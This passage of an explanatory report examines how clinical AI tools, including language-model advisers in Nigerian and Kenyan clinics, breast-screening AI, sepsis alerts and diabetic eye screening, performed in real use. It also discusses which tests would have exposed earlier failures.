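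Researchers could find out which difference mattered most by giving both sets of questions to the same systems and having the same doctors grade the answers by both methods. Feng and colleagues have published their questions, but NYU has released only a sample. Until someone does this, a hospital would do better to test the tools on its own doctors' questions than to trust either ranking. The best tool may also depend on the question. Adam Rodman, a doctor in Boston who took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses and a general model for second opinions on difficult cases.

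## Has advice from language models improved patients' outcomes?

The studies that ranked OpenEvidence against general models measured which answers doctors preferred. A few research teams have instead tested language models in working clinics, where the researchers could compare the models' advice with physical examinations, laboratory tests and patients' outcomes. The most informative of these studies took place in Nigeria and Kenya.

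### Three judgements of the same care plans

Abaluck and colleagues worked at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025. They studied health workers with a three-year diploma, who are sometimes the main providers of care in rural areas. Each of 660 patients went through the same steps:

1. A health worker questioned and examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. A language model read the notes and commented on the plan.
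3. The health worker revised the plan or left it alone.
4. A physician at the clinic examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
5. The physician assessed both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which one followed the feedback.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. The on-site physicians disagreed, but three academic physicians who later read the notes for 59 of the patients agreed with the health workers. The table shows the share of plans that each group thought contained an error.

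| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | 64% | 63% |
| On-site physicians, 59 patients | 93% | 90% |
| Academics, the same 59 patients | 63% | 48% |

Only the academics' result was too large to put down to chance. But it does not describe the average patient, because the researchers picked cases in which the on-site physicians thought the original plan was especially harmful or saw a big difference between the two plans.

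The researchers used laboratory tests to check the health workers' plans without relying on anyone's opinion of them. They offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, then looked at whether the plans had included the right test.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a positive result | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Of these, test in the original plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
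| Of these, test in the revised plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Tests for patients without the condition, original plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Tests for patients without the condition, revised plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |

The original plans included the right test for 19 of the 79 positive results, and the revised plans did so for 20. The model's advice prevented some unnecessary malaria tests but led to unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. The revised plans omitted the test for one patient with malaria whose original plan had included it, because the health worker misunderstood the advice. The model had advised confirming that the test was positive before treating the patient, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

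The on-site physicians ordered the right test for only 16 of the 79, so their judgement was not a perfect standard either.

### Why the academics saw more improvement

When the researchers read the cases, the disagreement seemed to be mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often led health workers to do more for these patients, and the academics expected greater benefits from this than the on-site physicians did. The academics may have been right, since they had more training and high blood pressure can cause a stroke years later. But the on-site physicians had met the patients, and may have doubted that the patients would keep taking the drugs.

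The model's advice also differed from the clinics' priorities. The researchers had instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of a severe heart condition. But in the sample reply they published about a patient with a painful leg joint, its first advice was to recheck and manage her blood pressure.

More generally, neither the model nor a remote reviewer can take into account a symptom that the health worker never asked about, so a plan can fit the notes perfectly without suiting the patient. Such gaps in the notes can explain only part of the disagreement in Nigeria, because the academics also had the on-site physicians' notes and the test results.

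Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the missing information affected the model by replacing the health workers' descriptions of the patients with the physicians' and asking for new feedback. The model's advice about tests moved somewhat closer to what the physicians had done, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have taken the plan further from the physician's.

Of the changes suggested in the original feedback, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have taken it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of the ones they followed brought the plan closer, so they chose only slightly better than random selection would have. Agreement with a physician is an imperfect measure, as it was for Watson for Oncology, although the physicians in this study had examined the patients.

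The study could not show whether the advice improved patients' health, because every patient received the physician's treatment. The paper does not name the model, which generated the advice seven to twelve months before the results appeared in January 2026.

### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, built a tool called AI Consult into its medical records software to advise clinicians while they treated patients. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, provide most of the care there. Whenever an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to a language model and then displays a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer may ignore, or a red warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

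*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics from January to April 2025, in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits.

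Patients reported little difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The gap could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

Some of the reduction in errors may reflect better notes rather than better care. Errors in the patient's history fell the most, by 32%, and an officer can correct these by writing down more. But the tool also changed decisions. In one case, an officer removed an unnecessary antibiotic after a red warning.

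OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool, paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the reviewers, though the reviewers' ratings were blinded. The team also had GPT-4.1 review the notes. Its ratings showed larger reductions in errors than the physicians' ratings did (19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment), so a developer who relied on an AI reviewer would have overstated the benefit.

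Officers needed encouragement to act on the advice. In the first month, officers with the tool left nearly as many serious problems uncorrected as officers without it. The tool's effect grew after Penda coached the tool's users individually and told them how they ranked against their colleagues.

### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, Agweyu and colleagues began enrolling patients in a trial of the same tool, again with GPT-4o. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

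The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failures.

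Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. Without adjustment, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77).

The adjustment could reverse the direction because the groups had very different mixes of clinics. The trial assigned officers rather than patients, so one clinic's patients could fall mostly into one group. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 90 and 585. If failure is more common at some clinics, the group with more patients there will look worse regardless of the tool. An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

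| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but the combined failure rate is higher with it because three-quarters of the patients seen with the tool were at the clinic that treats sicker people. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. The researchers also adjusted for the officer because officers differ, for example in how many patients they see at night.

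The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is based on only 196 failures, or about two per officer. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### What benefit could the trial have missed?

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.55 to 1.08. The tool may therefore have cut the odds of treatment failure by as much as 45% or raised them by as much as 8%. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial did not establish whether the tool reduced treatment failure, although they write in their summary that it "did not reduce treatment failure".

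Five fewer failures per 1,000 patients would be a modest benefit at low cost. The model cost about four US cents per patient, so preventing one failure would cost about $8, not counting the software and staff time. Spending on antibiotics also fell by 15 cents per patient.

The trial was too small to detect an effect of that size. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. By the usual formula, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take four to five times as many patients. Deaths and hospital admissions matter more, but they were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the other. The team's advisers calculated that detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

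The control group may also have benefited from the tool indirectly. Officers at the same clinic could discuss cases. In the earlier study, officers had also learned to avoid mistakes before a red warning appeared, and any who were in the trial's control group may have kept the habit. Either effect would make the tool look less useful than it is.

### Better notes, similar treatment

Expert reviewers again preferred the notes of officers who had the tool. These officers had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, reflects these ratings.

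The trial's more specific measures of treatment give less support to that headline result. Among patients with a fever, 42% of those whose officers had the tool received correct antibiotic treatment, including no antibiotic when none was needed, compared with 46% of those whose officers did not have it. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for officers without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The fever comparison involved only 315 patients and could have missed a real improvement, but the blood pressure comparison involved more than 5,500 and was less likely to miss one.

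Many of the mistakes that reviewers find may not affect a patient within two weeks. Judging by the published figures from the 2025 study, reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of visits without the tool, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Many of these patients would have recovered anyway. Other errors, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, do their damage much later, so a 14-day trial would miss the benefit of preventing them.

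Officers also ignored much of the advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought that 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

Following all of the advice would not have been safe either. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026), a separate study of AI Consult, found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the officers' final notes. In 118 encounters, the officer's first note contained a risk that the final note did not. The tool therefore seems to have removed risks more often than it added them, but these counts do not measure how serious the risks were.

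Penda's own staff had found no unsafe advice in an earlier audit of 99 cases. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful, they would almost certainly have found some, so the two reviews probably used different standards or looked at different versions of the tool.

### More favourable studies and what they measured

Other trials have reported clearer benefits, but for outcomes that come before any effect on health. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams et al., 2026) tested language models on 5,609 clinical questions collected from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. These questions are more realistic than exam questions because they came from people who treat patients. But the study measured the quality of the answers, not whether health workers acted on them or patients recovered.

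Two trials tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning, but neither measured patients' health. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement in a trial with 50 US physicians. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a later trial in Pakistan, found that among 60 physicians trained in AI, those with access to a model scored higher. Training may explain the difference, but the trials also differed in the doctors' experience and the models used.

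Patients' experience is also easier to improve than their health. Tao, Zhou and Ding describe a Chinese trial of PreA, a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. Patients' ratings of how easy it was to communicate rose from 3.44 to 3.99. Easier communication is valuable, but it does not show that patients received better treatment.

*评测成绩亮眼，为何医疗大模型还走不进医院* (Lin, 2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai on why medical models with impressive test scores have still not entered hospitals, quotes Chen Xiuyuan, a surgeon in Beijing. Chen said that a recent Ugandan study in *Nature Medicine* had found no improvement in patients' outcomes when a model worked fully automatically. Chen may have been thinking of the Kenyan trial, which appeared in that journal in June 2026, although the description does not fit it well because the Kenyan officers made every decision themselves.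 The remark includes no title or figures, so it should not count as evidence from a second trial.

### What the recommended care would cost

Even advice that does no medical harm can waste money. In October 2026, Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues published a study in which language models wrote care plans from the notes of 200 US outpatient and emergency visits. The researchers priced the tests and referrals in these plans and in the treating physicians' plans at 2026 Medicare rates. According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), the plans of 20 general-purpose models cost an average of $314 per visit, 3.2 times the physicians' $97. Averages for individual models ranged from $209 to $599.

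Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) attributed about half of the cost difference to tests. Physicians had ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits. In those visits, the models added tests 45% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. They often suggested standard blood panels. Instructions to save money reduced the excess but did not eliminate it, and systems built for medicine were no better at avoiding it.

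Some of the extra care was useful. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out. The physicians had also seen the patients, so it may be reasonable for a model with only a short note to recommend gathering more information. But the study did not follow patients, so it cannot show how much of the extra $217 would have improved anyone's health.

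The result describes what would happen if someone ordered everything a model suggested. In practice, clinicians reject some suggestions, and a clinic can instruct a model to follow local rules. In Kenya, the tool was associated with lower spending on antibiotics. In Nigeria, where the instructions warned against low-value tests, the tool reduced malaria testing but increased testing for other conditions.

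Models may also save money on difficult cases. Medical Economics reports that, on 56 such cases, a Microsoft system found the solution about four times as often as physicians did, at a 19.1% lower cost per case. The physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which probably made them slower to reach a diagnosis. Choosing tests well can save money on a hard case, which usually needs several, but in an ordinary visit the cheapest correct choice is often to order none.

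### Would a newer model have done better?

OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model was just over a year old when the first Kenyan results appeared in July 2025, and two years old when the trial's results appeared in June 2026. The trial used an updated version from May 2025, but much stronger models were available by the time its results appeared.

A newer model would probably give harmful advice less often and detect problems that GPT-4o missed, but officers would not necessarily act on its advice. They had already disregarded much advice that experts considered sound. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because officers find it awkward to change a plan they have already explained to the patient. A more capable but slower model might have helped them less.

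## Which clinical AI systems worked in practice, and how were they tested?

Google Flu Trends, Watson for Oncology and the first Epic Sepsis Model became famous because they disappointed people, so they do not show how often medical AI fails. Hospitals that quietly drop a poor program seldom publish a study of it, and reporters rarely cover programs that work as expected, although companies have good reason to publicise their successes. The known cases therefore leave out both failures and successes, in unknown proportions.

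Nobody appears to have measured the success rate of clinical AI as a whole. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) noted that hospitals widely use early warning tools but have little information on how the tools compare. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of sepsis alerts in emergency care, examined what happened once staff received the alerts. All three reported better treatment, such as faster antibiotics, and two reported better outcomes for patients. The success rate in this review could be anywhere from 2 in 11 to 10 in 11, depending on how many of the other eight models would have helped patients.

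Famous failures can show how a system goes wrong, but a flaw that successful systems also have cannot explain a failure on its own. Looking at some systems that did well therefore helps explain why others failed.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women who attended breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. It took place at four sites in southwest Sweden, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the AI group, a commercial program marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

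If nine in ten mammograms need one reading and the rest need two, 1,000 women require 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. This 45% reduction is close to the 44% that the researchers measured. The table combines the detection rates from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

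| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, tend to be more aggressive. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, and AusDoc's headline overstates this result.

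Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) for the AI group. Each extra cancer found at screening raises it, whether or not the woman benefits. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Radiologists may otherwise have found many of the other extra cancers at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Some might never have made the woman ill, and treating those does harm.

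Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which fits either explanation. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

Even so, this is a much better result than American clinics got from older mammography software, which marked images without helping radiologists find more cancers. Detection was also higher with AI in routine screening outside Sweden. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that it rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings in Denmark, while false positives fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, it was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither result came from a randomised trial, but they make it less likely that MASAI's gain was limited to a few Swedish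 radiologists. The reduction in workload is less likely to carry over to other countries, because those that use one radiologist per mammogram have no second reading to drop.

### Three hospital alerts linked to fewer deaths

TREWS is a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins. Scientific American reported that about 2,000 health workers at five hospitals used it over two years. After clinicians who tried it asked for a change, the developers delayed the alert until there was a sign that an organ was failing, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. The delay reduces warning time but should prevent false alarms. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of their Epic sepsis alerts in 2023.

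Patients whose TREWS alerts were confirmed by a clinician had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays than other patients with alerts. But clinicians may confirm sepsis more readily when the symptoms are clear, or when the ward is quiet and everyone gets better care, so confirmation may not explain the whole difference. The finding suggests that acting on alerts helps. Because every patient in the comparison had an alert, it does not measure how many more patients survive at a hospital with TREWS than at one without it.

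COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, is unusual because it makes no prediction when a patient's data look unlike anything in its training records. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes this design, which labels such patients "indeterminate" to reduce false alarms.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the COMPOSER model in two emergency departments. It compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the departments adopted the model with 1,152 from the 145 days after. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month, and nurses responded to more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately.

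In-hospital mortality was 9.5% after the hospitals introduced COMPOSER. The researchers estimated that it would otherwise have been 11.4%, and credited the alert with a fall of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives. Mortality before the change was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical projection that mortality would have risen without the alert. A rise is plausible because the later period was mostly winter, but the patients in the two periods were about equally ill by the measures the researchers recorded. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

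The largest of these studies involved the Deterioration Index from Epic, whose sepsis model did badly at Michigan. The index uses 31 items from the patient's record to estimate the risk that any hospital patient will rapidly get worse, and it updates the estimate every 15 minutes. Becker's Hospital Review reported that RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, first tested the index at its main hospital, found it too sensitive and corrected it. The group also decided to send the most urgent alerts to rapid response teams, the critical care staff who go to patients whose condition is worsening, instead of to the bedside nurse or the patient's doctor.

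RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports results for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Rapid response teams attended 37.5% of these patients' stays, up from 25.3%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment for patients' risk and 18% after it, so the later patients were probably at somewhat lower risk to begin with.

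Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, wrote that the study "proved" the alerts reduced mortality. The hospital group more cautiously credited a combination of staff training, greater awareness and alerts, and the study's senior author said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes only an association.

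### Why before-and-after comparisons are weaker

When a hospital compares mortality before and after it adopts a system, other changes during that time, such as hiring more nurses or the end of a COVID-19 wave, can affect the result. As in the studies of survival with Watson, researchers can adjust only for what they recorded.

Less obviously, the system can change which patients count as high-risk. Suppose that 1,000 patients score above the high-risk threshold in a year and 231 of them die. Staff then get training on the score and measure vital signs more often. The next year, 242 less seriously ill patients also cross the threshold for an hour or two, and all of them survive.

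| | High-risk patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 231 | 23.1% |
| After | 1,242 | 231 | 18.6% |

In this invented example, mortality falls by the same amount as it did at RWJBarnabas, although no lives are saved. The study's risk adjustment should remove at least part of such an effect. The same problem can arise with sepsis, because diagnosis depends partly on what staff look for and record. Biesack (2026) notes in *Beyond the Alert* that recorded sepsis cases in Massachusetts more than tripled in a decade.

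The two San Diego departments recorded about 7.2 patients with sepsis per day before COMPOSER and 7.9 after. Multiplying by the mortality rates gives roughly 0.74 deaths per day before and 0.75 after. The share of patients who died fell, but the number of deaths per day did not. More winter infections could explain the increase in patients, and since the added patients do not seem to have been less ill, COMPOSER may still have saved lives. The study cannot show whether it did, because both departments adopted the alert and left no comparison group.

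In a randomised trial, the same staff treat both groups over the same period, and researchers can count deaths among everyone they assigned, whether or not anyone diagnosed sepsis. There is less evidence from trials of this kind. The review of 11 studies included only one, at a single centre in Thailand. It found that 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alert, compared with about 60% when they did not. The two studies that found better patient outcomes, of TREWS and COMPOSER, were not randomised. Boussina and colleagues cite a randomised trial of another model that found lower mortality, but it had only 142 patients. MetroHealth's trial of Epic's sepsis alerts was also small.

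A hospital that cannot randomise can compare patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be almost equally ill. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method to test the Deterioration Index at another hospital, where an alert prompted nurses and doctors to discuss the patient. Patients above the threshold had fewer emergencies, a measure that included calls to the rapid response team. At RWJBarnabas, more rapid response calls counted as a sign of success. Both interpretations are reasonable because the teams played different roles, but it is impossible to tell from the number of calls alone whether patients benefited.

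### An eye test with targets set in advance

IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, had the most tightly controlled accuracy test. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it to give a result without a doctor's review, which made it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The trial behind that decision, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care practices.

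IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but the design made it hard to favour the product. The company fixed the software and its threshold beforehand, and an outside firm then denied the company access until the data were final. Existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye before took the photographs after four hours of training. An independent centre decided who had the disease from retinal scans and wider photographs taken by certified photographers.

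| | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval | Level the trial had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 75% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 77.5% |

Both results exceeded their targets. The bottom of the range also exceeded the target for specificity, but not for sensitivity. The trial therefore showed convincingly that true sensitivity was above 75%, but not that it was above 85%.

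An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. At that rate it would miss 3 of every 100 cases, but in the trial it missed about 13 of every 100. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the trial's stricter standard for deciding who had the disease, the better photographs used for that standard, and a less selected group of patients. IDx-DR therefore also had a gap between laboratory and clinical performance, but the trial measured it before the product went on sale.

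The trial also tested whether staff could take usable photographs, a step that caused a lot of trouble for Google's retinal model in Thailand. The software checked the quality of each photograph within seconds, and if several attempts failed, staff used eye drops to widen the patient's pupils. About a quarter of patients needed the drops. The software gave a result for 96.1% of patients with a completed reference grading.

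The researchers did not measure whether screening saved anyone's sight. That may depend more on how many people take the test than on a few points of accuracy, because fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. Suppose 100 people have the disease. If 50 see a specialist who detects 95% of cases, about 48 get a diagnosis. If 80 take a test at their regular clinic that detects 87%, about 70 do. A later randomised trial, ACCESS, supports this reasoning. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that autonomous screening raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%.

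### How these systems differed from the failures

The table sets the systems that did well beside three that did not.

| System | Who acted on the output | Local adjustment | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI's software | Radiologists already reading the scans | Little reported | Randomised trial: cancers found at and between screenings |
| IDx-DR | Clinic staff, by referring the patient | None | Prospective trial: accuracy |
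| TREWS | Doctors and nurses | Alert changed at clinicians' request | Prospective cohort: deaths |
| COMPOSER | Nurses, by calling a doctor | Developed at the same university | Before and after: deaths |
| Deterioration Index | Rapid response teams | Pilot, then correction | Before and after: deaths |
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | Doctors and nurses | Choice of threshold | Past records: accuracy |
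| Watson for Oncology | Oncologists | At some hospitals | Agreement with doctors |
| Older mammography software | Radiologists | Little reported | Past mammograms: cancers marked |

The clearest difference is how well the test matched the intended use. The IDx-DR trial enrolled the kinds of patients, staff and clinics the product was meant for, and MASAI took place within ordinary screening. Watson's testers checked whether it agreed with specialists, but many hospitals wanted it because they had too few specialists. It is easier to match a test to the intended use when the task is narrow. Sánchez's review found that AI helped doctors with well-defined detection tasks. In one colonoscopy trial, for example, the share of patients with a detected precancerous growth rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. The review found no such benefit for open-ended diagnosis, but that conclusion rests on a single trial.

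Local adjustment mattered less consistently. The alerts that rely on patient records were all adjusted locally, which makes sense because hospitals record information differently. IDx-DR was not, and Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, said adopting its software involved little more than connecting it to existing computer systems. Both programs analyse images from a standard procedure, so there may have been less to adjust.

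The successful systems also gave their output to someone who could readily use it. A rapid response team's job is to visit patients who are getting worse, and MASAI's software changed the number of readings without requiring anyone to respond to an alarm. *When the algorithm passes the test* suggests that clinicians' involvement in the design was a major reason TREWS did better than Epic's sepsis model, but notes that the two also differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support they received from hospitals.

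These comparisons have the same weakness as a list of famous failures, because both start from systems with known results and look for what they have in common. Penda Health's tool in Kenya was part of the clinics' ordinary software but did not clearly help patients, so good design for the workplace may be necessary but does not guarantee a benefit.

The systems in the table also succeeded by different measures. IDx-DR was accurate on new patients in the clinics where staff would use it. The MASAI trial tested more than accuracy and showed that radiologists using AI found more cancers with less work. Only the hospital alerts were linked to fewer deaths, and none of the three studies of those alerts was randomised.

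### Did testing make the systems better?

Some local trials took place early enough for problems to be fixed, and they clearly changed the product. Clinicians' reactions led the TREWS developers to delay the alert, and the pilot at RWJBarnabas revealed excessive alerts before the other ten hospitals adopted the index.

The IDx-DR trial established how accurate the software was but could not improve it, because the company had already locked it. MASAI similarly tested a program that was already on sale. The prospect of a demanding trial may still have improved IDx-DR before the lock. The company had discussed the accuracy targets with the FDA and knew that beginners would take the photographs, which gave it a strong reason to build in an immediate quality check. However, the published trial does not show what the company would have built otherwise.

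Testing also filters systems. If developers abandon the ones that do badly in pilots, those that reach a large trial will be better on average even if no test led to an improvement. This filtering still protects patients, but it makes published trials a poor guide to how much testing improves a product. To separate filtering from improvement, researchers would have to follow a group of systems from their first pilots, including those that hospitals later drop, and record what the developers changed after each test. Those records would also provide the missing success rate.

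## Which tests would have caught the failures, and why were they not run?

The systems that failed publicly had all done well in an earlier test. For each system, the table lists that test, the mistaken assumption, and the simplest test that would probably have revealed the problem.

| System | Favourable test | Assumption that broke | Cheapest revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | Correlation with official flu figures | Searches would keep the same relationship to flu | Compare each estimate with the latest official figure |
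| Watson for Oncology | Agreement with hospital specialists | Agreement meant good advice | Have independent specialists judge the disagreements blind |
| Pneumonia classifier | X-rays pooled from two hospitals | The score reflected the lungs | Score each hospital separately |
| Collapsed-lung classifier | Held-back X-rays | Test patients resembled undiagnosed ones | Score only patients without chest drains |
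| Models that read images | Medical questions with images | Answering required the image | Remove the image |
| Google's eye-screening system | Photographs clear enough to grade | Clinics could supply such photographs | Have nurses take photographs in a few clinics |
| Older mammography software | Marks on cancers missed in old mammograms | Radiologists would act on correct marks | Have radiologists read old mammograms with and without marks |
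| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | Records that identified sepsis by billing codes | The model was ahead of the doctor | Count only scores from before the doctor's first order |
| Chatbots for the public | Exam questions and complete case descriptions | People would supply the facts and use the answer | Give scenarios to paid volunteers |
| Model advising Nigerian health workers | Ratings from doctors who read the notes | Better notes meant better care | Have a physician examine the same patients |

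Seven of the ten tests in the last column need no new patients or volunteers. They reuse old records, images or questions, and mainly require time from a few analysts or specialists.

These tests are more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. Nobody suspected the chest drains until a radiologist had looked through the network's mistakes, so it is better to routinely read a sample of errors than to check for any particular shortcut. For models that use patient records, *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) suggests a general check of whether the conditions that make a model accurate still hold when hospital staff most need the model.

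### How much did each assumption matter?

Raman and colleagues offer a way to organise the search for broken assumptions. They write the evaluation–deployment gap as an approximate sum:

performance in use − benchmark performance ≈ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γₙ

Each Γ (gamma) is the change in performance that comes from one assumption, and it is about zero if that assumption holds in use. If all the assumptions hold, the benchmark score is a good forecast.

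The researchers sort assumptions by the data a tester needs to check them. Task assumptions are about the exchange with the model, such as who words the question and whether there are follow-up messages. A tester can check these by comparing real conversations with the benchmark's questions. Outcome assumptions are about what happens outside the conversation, such as whether people follow the advice and whether the measured outcome reflects their health. A benchmark cannot check these, however good its questions are, because it has no record of what people did after the conversation.

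Their worked example uses the Oxford trial, in which members of the public consulted chatbots about invented illnesses. It relaxes one assumption at a time:

| Condition | Correct | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full description, one message | 95% | – |
| Patients' wording, one message | 83% | −12 |
| Patients' wording, several messages | 64% | −19 |
| Final answers from real users | 34% | −30 |

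Task assumptions account for 31 points of the gap and outcome assumptions for the other 30. A more realistic benchmark could therefore have revealed about half the gap, but finding the rest required a study of users.

These figures come from a single study, and Raman and colleagues present them as an illustration. The individual contributions also depend on the order of the steps. If doctors' descriptions had scored 80% when spread over several messages, taking that step first would attribute 15 points to the conversation and 16 to the wording, instead of 19 and 12. The total for task assumptions would still be 31.

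The last 30 points are a remainder, so they include anything else that changed between a model's replies and a user's answer. Some of those points may come from the scoring, which favoured longer lists of conditions.

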